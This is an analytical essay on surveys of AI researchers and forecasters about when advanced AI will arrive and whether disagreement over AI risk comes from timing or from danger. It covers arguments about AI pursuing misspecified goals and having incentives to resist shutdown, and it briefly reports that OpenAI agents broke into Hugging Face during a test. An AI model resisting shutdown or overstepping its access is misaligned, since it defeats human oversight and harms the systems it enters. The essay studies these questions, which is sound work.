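The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so AGI in that sense should arrive no later than machines that can do every task. But its experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, even though they answered over a year later, after more rapid progress. Either the two groups have very different views or they answered very different kinds of question.

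### How much the wording matters

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts is the gap between the dates researchers give for HLMI and for full automation. An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in every AI Impacts survey, researchers have put full automation more than fifty years after HLMI. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, even though the two questions went to random samples of the same population.

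*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers possible reasons without settling on one. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked about four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had respondents name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. These questions may have brought to mind hard cases that a question about "every task" does not. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption in the HLMI question, but not in the full automation question.

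Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability that the milestone would come by then. In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

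Analysts also have to turn the answers into a single date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this requires judgement calls, first in fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then in combining the curves.

Suppose a researcher gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, 20% within twenty and 40% within fifty. The researcher hasn't named a year by which the chance reaches 50%, so that year depends on the curve the analyst fits to the answers. The combined forecast also depends on how the analyst averages different researchers' answers. If five researchers are each nearly certain of a different year (2030, 2035, 2040, 2100 and 2200), the average of their years is 2081. If the analyst averages their probabilities instead, as AI Impacts does, the combined forecast passes 50% in 2040.

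*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a question that asks panelists which scenario comes closest to what they expect. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, it is a useful assistant but not transformative. Two panelists who both expect the engineering but not the novels could choose different scenarios. The post also cites an earlier survey on existential risk, also published by the institute, in which a change of wording altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000. No question about dates has shown so large an effect, but the result suggests that some survey answers may be unreliable.

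The gap between AI researchers (2042) and AI safety leaders (2033) is nine years. That is about half of the gap between asking for years and asking for probabilities, and less than a sixth of the gap between the two definitions in the December 2024 survey. The safety leaders also answered 14 months after the researchers. In the 14 months before the researchers answered, their date had moved five years earlier, so the two groups might have been closer if surveyed at the same time.

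But HLMI may be the wrong answer to compare with. Under the summit's definition, a job role is automatable when machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". The full automation question uses almost the same wording, and the researchers' date for it was 2098, which puts the two groups 65 years apart. The summit's threshold of 90% of roles is easier to meet than a threshold of every occupation, since the last few jobs could take much longer to automate than the rest. Nobody has asked researchers about the 90% threshold, so how much of the gap would remain is unknown.

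The published median forecasts can support arguing either that worried and unworried people roughly agree on when advanced AI will arrive or that their estimates are two generations apart.

The safety leaders clearly agreed with one another more than respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did. Half of the leaders gave a date between 2031 and 2036, and none gave one later than 2045, while the survey respondents' answers ranged very widely. This is partly a selection effect, since people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to go into AI safety or to attend a summit on existential risk. The leaders' agreement therefore adds little to the case for 2033.

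The spread of forecasters' best guesses is also different from each forecaster's own uncertainty. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave the same probabilities for 2028 and 2165. Both are well known for expecting AI to arrive early, but each gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive by 2165.

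In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all of their questions, roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own answers. Two experts whose best guesses are fifteen years apart may therefore each consider the other's date quite plausible.

Experts can disagree sharply even when a question names a specific achievement and a fixed date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the same panel's forecasts of whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, while another quarter gave only 30%.

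### Which forecasts came true

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that few people say exactly how fast AI has progressed or whether anyone predicted it. Nobody can yet check a forecast that HLMI will arrive in 2042, and the forecasts whose dates have passed were mostly about benchmarks, competitions and particular uses of AI over a few years.

Generalist forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). One surprise doesn't show much, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but in 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results also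 suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' predictions with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, he suggests, a reader who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

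Todd includes himself among the people who underestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which many readers dismissed as company hype. He was right that the four drivers of progress he named would keep working, but the capabilities he projected for the end of 2026 were too modest. Although he counts his own errors, he argued for early AGI and so has an interest in finding that progress beat expectations. His ranking would be more convincing if it came from someone who had not taken a position.

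The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much less flattering picture of prominent people. By September 2026 it had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracks, and only one had come true, the prediction of an olympiad gold medal by 2025. These are the four misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
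- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The ledger's curators pick the most prominent public predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest, and they count a near miss the same as a large one. Anthropic said in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That is one company's account of its own work, and it is weak evidence about software in general. But it suggests that Amodei's forecast was fairly accurate for Anthropic, though the date was somewhat too early, which is the kind of error Todd describes. Hinton's forecast was more seriously wrong, since radiologists still have jobs five years after his deadline.

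Three of the misses are at least partly about what happens in workplaces, while the one success was about a test. Five forecasts are far too few to establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect if AI systems gain abilities faster than hospitals and firms reorganise around them. AI repeatedly beating benchmark forecasts is a good reason to expect more capable systems sooner, but a weaker one to expect earlier changes in the wider world.

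The AI Impacts surveys also give some evidence that researchers do not always underestimate the pace of progress. Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asks when AI will manage specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Respondents to subsequent surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey and earlier dates for three. The 2016 respondents may have been too optimistic about many of these tasks, even if they were too pessimistic about HLMI.

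Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while these task forecasts moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A smaller shift is natural for the tasks, since they were expected much sooner than HLMI to begin with. But researchers seem to have changed their HLMI forecasts for reasons beyond the particular tasks they expected AI to do soon.

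Older surveys gave dates close to current ones. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that could do most professions. The median answer was a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Researchers in December 2024 gave a date at the early end of that 2040 to 2050 range for AI that could do every task, which is considerably harder. The 2012 forecasts may turn out to be about right or too late, but they don't support the common joke that advanced AI is always thirty years away, since the predicted wait fell from about thirty years in 2012 to 18 in 2024.

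AI Impacts itself says in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that there is little reason to think the researchers' forecasts are highly reliable. It treats them as rough estimates that justify a closer look at the subject, and adds that policy always depends on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. This seems right, because a government that postpones work on AI safety until 2050 is also relying on a forecast, and probably a worse one.

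### What better forecasts could settle

The definition of advanced AI makes much less difference at the early end of the forecasts, which matters most for deciding when to start safety work. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecasts for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart at the 50% mark but only ten years apart at the 10% mark (2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation). If safety work takes twenty years and should be ready by the time the chance of advanced AI reaches 10%, it should have begun in 2007 under the first definition or 2017 under the second, both before the survey took place.

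Hanson's forecast of a century or more seems extreme next to 2042, but it is close to the later of the two dates researchers gave in 2023, which was 2116 for full automation. He disagrees with those researchers more about the chance that it comes early. They gave a 10% chance of full automation within 14 years, while on his view of progress in many small steps, that chance is negligible. Neither surveys that report only a median nor arguments over whose best guess is right can test this difference.

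The recent record should still make a sceptic like B less confident of a long wait. Nearly every group outside the AI companies underestimated progress over the past 18 months. It would be odd to keep a distant date unchanged after that, unless one had predicted the benchmark results and still expected the rest to take decades. Some sceptics take roughly that view, because they doubt that test results translate into work done. For them, the useful forecasts are about jobs, research output and the physical economy, and few of those have reached their target dates.

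Some forecasts can be checked in 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, compared the expectations of the company's staff with those of American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. More than half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The Nobel question is a better test of whose view of AI progress is more accurate, because both groups were forecasting the same thing. Both could be right about their own jobs, since a programmer's work may be much easier to automate than a nurse's.

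Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both Anthropic staff and American workers, those who thought AI would do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in the two groups. They seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will be by a given date, and to agree roughly on what that would mean for employment. A and B differ over catastrophe in the same way. But people can draw on past recessions and factory closures when they think about unemployment, and those who agree about what automation does to jobs may still disagree about whether advanced AI would escape human control.

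## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Someone who expects advanced AI in 2100 and isn't worried about it may be unworried because of the date or for a different reason. Finding out which requires asking the same people when it will arrive, how dangerous it will be and whether to work on the danger now. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about all three since 2016, and smaller studies have looked more closely at their reasons. Most of the researchers take the danger at least somewhat seriously, but in 2016 most also thought that other problems in AI were a better use of their time. Their answers fit several explanations, including that they thought the danger was real but that it was too early to work on it.

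### The AI Impacts surveys and their critics

AI Impacts tries to write individually to everyone who has recently published at certain leading AI research venues. It started with two machine learning conferences and expanded in 2023 to five conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Venues | Respondents analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 22% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% |
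| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% |

The number of respondents for the latest survey comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, but AI Impacts excluded from its analysis some respondents it had invited by mistake.

To fit in more topics, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random share of respondents, sometimes as few as 5%. As it explains in its reply to critics, at least 95% of respondents in 2023 answered some version of each of the two types of question that mention extinction. Some critics saw the small numbers beside these questions and mistakenly thought that most people had skipped them.

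The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has made a more serious objection, that the questions are loaded. Repeated questions about human extinction might lead people to report more worry than they would otherwise feel. AI Impacts tries to guard against this by asking about the same subject in several ways. In 2023 it used three versions of its main extinction question, and the median answer was 5% or 10% for each version. Half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before any mention of extinction.

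This defence is weaker for the survey's questions about Stuart Russell's argument, which matter most for the claim about timing. They open with a summary of Russell's case but not of the case against it. But that slant should make people more likely to call the problem important, not more likely to say that other work is a better use of time today, so it probably doesn't explain the result that best supports the popular claim.

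The low response rates also raise the worry that people who fear AI may be more willing to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in it. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

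The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest, so at most roughly that share could have come from the AI safety community.

These checks can't rule out bias, and AI Impacts doesn't claim they do. In 2024 it asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. Two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to prevent what such research might lead to, including campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are far too few to show how common that attitude is.

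AI Impacts also admits that it doesn't know which disasters its respondents have in mind, because the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. This makes it harder to tell how many fear specifically that AI systems will escape human control.

### Russell's argument

Russell's version of that fear is that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose a factory's owners tell a capable system to maximise output and forget to mention the river next door. Nothing in the system's goal protects the river, so the system may drain it to raise output slightly. The more capable the system is, the more damage it can do in pursuing the goal its owners wrote down.

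After summarising the argument, AI Impacts asks whether it points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is compared with those others. Slate Star Codex lists the 2016 answers to the questions on importance and value:

| Is it an important problem? | 2016 | How valuable is work on it today? | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
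| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less than other problems | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

So 70% thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63% thought work on it was less valuable than work on other problems. Alexander took this to mean that researchers find the danger plausible but don't see much point in working on it yet. He called this a charitable reading. (He also disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend.)

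At least 33% of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important but considered work on it less valuable than other work. This is the minimum because 63% gave the work a low value, and people who dismissed the problem can account for at most 30 of those percentage points. That is a large group, but a researcher who considers a problem only moderately important may never intend to work on it.

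A better match for B, who accepts the danger but would wait, is someone who called the problem very important or among the most important and still rated work on it today below other work. Based on the percentages, this group could be anywhere from 2% to 39% of respondents. It would be 2% if nearly everyone who gave the work a low rating came from the 61% who thought the problem moderately important or less, and 39% if it included everyone who thought the problem at least very important. Narrowing the range would require each person's answers to both questions.

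*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that in 2023, 41% of respondents considered the problem very important and 13% put it among the most important in the field, a total of 54%, up from 39% in 2016. Respondents also rated it as more urgent than the 2016 respondents had, but they still didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Answers in 2022 showed the same pattern.

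If researchers placed a low value on working on Russell's problem today because advanced AI seemed distant, we would expect that value to rise as the expected date gets closer. It did rise after 2016. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the pattern of answers stayed the same. This is evidence against the timing explanation, though not very strong evidence, because respondents were comparing Russell's problem with other problems. If faster progress also makes work on misinformation or cyberattacks more urgent, Russell's problem can become more urgent without moving up the ranking.

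### Other reasons to work on something else

AI Impacts asked researchers to compare Russell's problem with other problems today. It didn't ask them to compare working on it today with working on it in twenty years, so the answers don't show whether they wanted to postpone the work. This is the main obstacle to reading the answers as "important, but not yet".

Another possible explanation is that researchers think they can't make progress on Russell's problem. In 2023, 57% said it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. The original post in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a forum discussion of the results, calls it crazy not to put the problem among the most important in the field. A reader replies by citing the mathematician Richard Hamming, who held that what makes a problem important is "that you have a reasonable attack".

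This explanation partly overlaps with timing. A researcher might think the problem is intractable now but will become easier once there are more advanced systems to study, as Shah and Gleave expected in 2019. But someone who thinks it will always be intractable has no reason to return to it. And if the problem is hard because it needs decades of work, that is a reason to start sooner. Respondents could answer "much harder" and "less valuable" for any of these reasons or a mixture of them.

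Researchers also have other worries. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents to the December 2024 survey thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figures for two scenarios closer to Russell's, a powerful AI with badly set goals and an AI that causes a catastrophe, were 46% and 43%. Respondents could rate a scenario highly because it would be very bad or because it is very likely, so these answers don't show that researchers consider false information worse than losing control of AI. They do show that many researchers would rather see people work on another AI problem first.

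Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This seems to be the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate and for excluding about a fifth of completed answers. The result is still compatible with AI Impacts' own, because someone can give human extinction a 5% chance and name another problem when asked an open question about what worries them most.

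In 2023, 55% of the researchers surveyed also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", while only 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". The question didn't specify whose concerns, and some respondents were probably thinking of killer robots in films rather than Russell's concerns. But a misunderstanding would remain one even if advanced AI were five years away, so these answers look much more like doubt about the danger than about when advanced AI will arrive.

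Alexander suggests, less flatteringly, that people often accept an argument without acting on it. Many agree that a poor family's basic needs matter more than their own luxuries and that they could give the luxury money away, but they don't because it would be hard and make them look odd. Researchers in 2016 may have felt the same about AI risk. Alexander made a rough calculation of how large the discrepancy could be. About half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, 40% thought it more likely than not that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and 70% thought Russell had a point. If these views were independent, about 14% of researchers would hold all three, yet only 1.4% called work on the problem much more valuable than other work.

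The calculation assumes the views are independent, and Alexander admits he didn't have the individual answers to check this. Treating everyone outside the 1.4% as inconsistent is also a bit harsh. A researcher who thinks work on Russell's problem is exactly as valuable as other work should want a fair number of people on it, which in 2016 would have meant many more than there were. Including researchers who hold that view, 36% of respondents thought the problem deserved at least as much effort as the average problem in the field.

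Researchers are more supportive when the question is about what society should do. About 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024 said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it currently does. AI Impacts defined that research as any work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, so it includes much besides Russell's problem. Still, most of these researchers evidently don't think all safety work is premature.

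Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop over the next five years. In December 2024, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster progress and 29% preferred the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers who want a slowdown within five years see the speed of AI development as a problem for the present generation, though they may be worried about jobs or misinformation rather than catastrophe.

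### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about how far away AGI is. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He recruited most of the safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded his study.

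Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for six of them, with the share of all respondents who agreed:

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
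| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.76 |

(Field's abstract gives 78% for the last statement.)

Of all the results in these surveys, the 42% most directly supports the popular claim. Since 77% also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions. This group looks much like B, but some of them may have been thinking of catastrophic risks that don't involve AGI, such as engineered viruses or autonomous weapons.

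Distance clearly divides safety researchers from academics, and so does the question of whether existing methods can produce AGI, which probably affects people's dates. But the groups are further apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and on whether people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. The academics' average for the off switch is close to neutral, while the safety researchers reject the idea almost unanimously. Neither of these disagreements is about dates. The comparison is rough, because there were only about ten safety researchers, and possibly fewer. (All of their averages are whole numbers of sevenths, as they would be if seven people had answered.)

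Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may become uncontrollable. They tend to expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think researchers should be concerned. Field reports that the belief that AGI is too far away also correlates highly with other beliefs, but it doesn't appear in his diagram of the strongest links.

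The clusters suggest that people who dismiss AGI as distant often also think it will be controllable. They may be more like D, who doubts both that AGI will arrive soon and that it will be dangerous, than like B. If timing divided the two camps, we would expect many people to combine the agent view with a belief that AGI is far off.

Field found a strong correlation between how seriously people take AI risk and when they think we should build AGI. He calls their answers "timelines", but they are preferences, ranging from never to as fast as possible. Unsurprisingly, people who think AGI is dangerous would like it to come later, and the correlation doesn't show when they expect it.

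Field attributes much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with AI safety. One of the terms he tested was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. He writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

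Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Knowledge might reduce scepticism, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, including an excerpt by Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If sceptics were sceptical only because they hadn't met the arguments, Russell's excerpt should have changed more minds than the WIRED article. Respondents became slightly more concerned overall, but Field found no significant difference between the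 texts. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text.

### Dates and concern in the same person

Field took his nine statements from an earlier set of interviews. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked them whether and when AI would be able to do all current human jobs, then presented two arguments that AI could be dangerous. The first, which was close to Russell's, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down.

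About three-quarters of the researchers said at some point in their interviews that AI this capable would arrive eventually. Of those, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% thought 50 to 200 years, 18% thought more than 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100% because some people changed their answers as they talked. These dates were generally much later than those in the AI Impacts surveys from around the same time.

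The group was fairly evenly split on the danger. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation. Those who rejected it commonly said that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch mistakes before anyone released a system, or that perfect alignment isn't necessary. Some pointed out that humans don't share one another's goals perfectly either. The most common replies to the argument about shutdown were that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that created such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it.

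None of these common replies is about when highly intelligent systems will arrive. Gates's questions didn't invite such a reply, because both arguments begin by supposing that these systems exist. The answers are therefore a good test of whether researchers would still disagree about the danger if they set the date aside, and many clearly did. Another 17 people said they worried more about misuse of AI than about AI with the wrong goals, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

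Gates asked the same people about dates and danger, so the interviews allow a direct comparison. Researchers who thought human-level AI would never arrive were less likely to accept either argument. Among the rest, later dates did not consistently go with greater doubt. Those who expected human-level AI within 50 years and those who expected it after more than 200 were both more likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions than those who expected it in between. The groups were small and the answers varied widely, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

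Willingness to work on the problem was much more closely related to when researchers expected human-level AI. Gates asked some of them whether they would work on alignment, and those who expected human-level AI later were less interested. Everyone already working on long-term safety expected it within 50 years. Those who thought it was more than 200 years away were about as uninterested as those who thought it would never happen.

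In this group, the expected date seems to have affected people's willingness to work on alignment more than their belief in the argument for it, roughly as the deferral argument predicts. The evidence is thin, because only 55 people answered the question about working on alignment, and only 13 of them said they might be interested. Gates was also less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never arrive, to avoid frustrating them. The most sceptical researchers are therefore largely missing from the comparison.

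The uninterested researchers mostly gave reasons to do with their own position. They had other research priorities and skills, or felt they weren't at the forefront of the relevant work. Some said they would first need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. They were waiting for evidence, which could arrive long before human-level AI does. Anyone who gave that reason in 2022 should find it much harder to defend now, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

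Slate Star Codex mentions past research that found only a modest correlation between early dates and high estimates of risk. AI Impacts has since collected far more data. In its 2023 survey, about 1,700 respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and nearly all respondents estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists. The survey's main results report the two sets of answers separately, but AI Impacts could match them person by person to see whether researchers who expect HLMI in 2035 give higher estimates of the risk of such an outcome than those who expect it in 2100.

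## What happened when worried and sceptical forecasters worked together

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters this century and had incentives to persuade one another. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

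The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so short-term forecasts probably explain little of this eightfold gap. For example, the experts forecast that AI would reach the olympiad gold-medal standard in 2030, and the superforecasters forecast 2035. AI reached it in 2025. The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some of the gap may therefore come from how each group thinks about unprecedented disasters in general, although the two groups differed much more about AI.

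Scott Alexander suggested another explanation, that many participants had perhaps never encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions may not have been enough to absorb them. In April and May 2023, the institute brought 22 people together to work only on AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and say what evidence would change their minds. The institute invited eleven sceptics who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, it started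 with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general. But it didn't choose them for their views on when transformative AI would arrive, so the gap could have come from disagreement about either timing or danger.

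The forecasters all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this more narrowly than most writers do. It counted only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, annual world output stayed below $1 trillion or the population stayed below one million. A future in which AI systems took control but billions of people lived on would usually not count.

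The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

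| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Persuasion explained little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

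Few of the sceptics' explanations were about dates. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.10% to 0.12%, partly because they now thought it more likely that someone could build a superintelligence within 77 years. Another lowered theirs from 3% to 2% after coming to expect AI progress to stagnate.

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each position. The two groups' lists mostly matched, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups did not disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. This seems mostly right, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed an important omission. The concerned group's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics left that claim out when they listed the concerned group's arguments.

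### Dates and the gap in risk

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The institute defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is roughly comparable to AGI. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of arrival gives a rough figure for conditional risk:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
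|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Catastrophe divided by arrival | 23% | 0.13% |

The two groups' figures in the last row differ by a factor of about 170. They would be about the same if the groups resembled A and B, who agree about the danger and differ over dates. The sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century, so disagreement over whether it will arrive by then explains none of the gap.

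Combining medians is inexact, because the median estimates of catastrophe and of arrival may come from different sceptics. But the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. A sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and shared the concerned group's 23% conditional risk would have to put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 0.5%, rather than 90%.

A bigger problem is that a deadline as distant as 2100 can hide differences over timing. The sceptics may have expected powerful AI much later in the century than the concerned group did, which would leave little time for a catastrophe before the deadline. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

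A question about economic growth avoids much of this problem. The institute asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Such growth would be far faster than any in the modern record and is a reasonable stand-in for transformative AI. The groups did disagree about timing on this question. The concerned group's median probability was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. The highest forecast from a sceptic was 11%, below the concerned group's lowest of 15%.

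Participants then estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2100, assuming such growth happens by 2070. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, while the median concerned participant gave 26%. Even on the concerned group's timeline, then, the sceptics' median estimate was about fifty times lower.

Across both groups, ten people thought rapid economic growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful systems, while others took it as a sign that such systems existed and would become dangerous. People who agreed about when the economy will take off could therefore still disagree about whether that would raise or lower the risk.

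#### The 405-year gap

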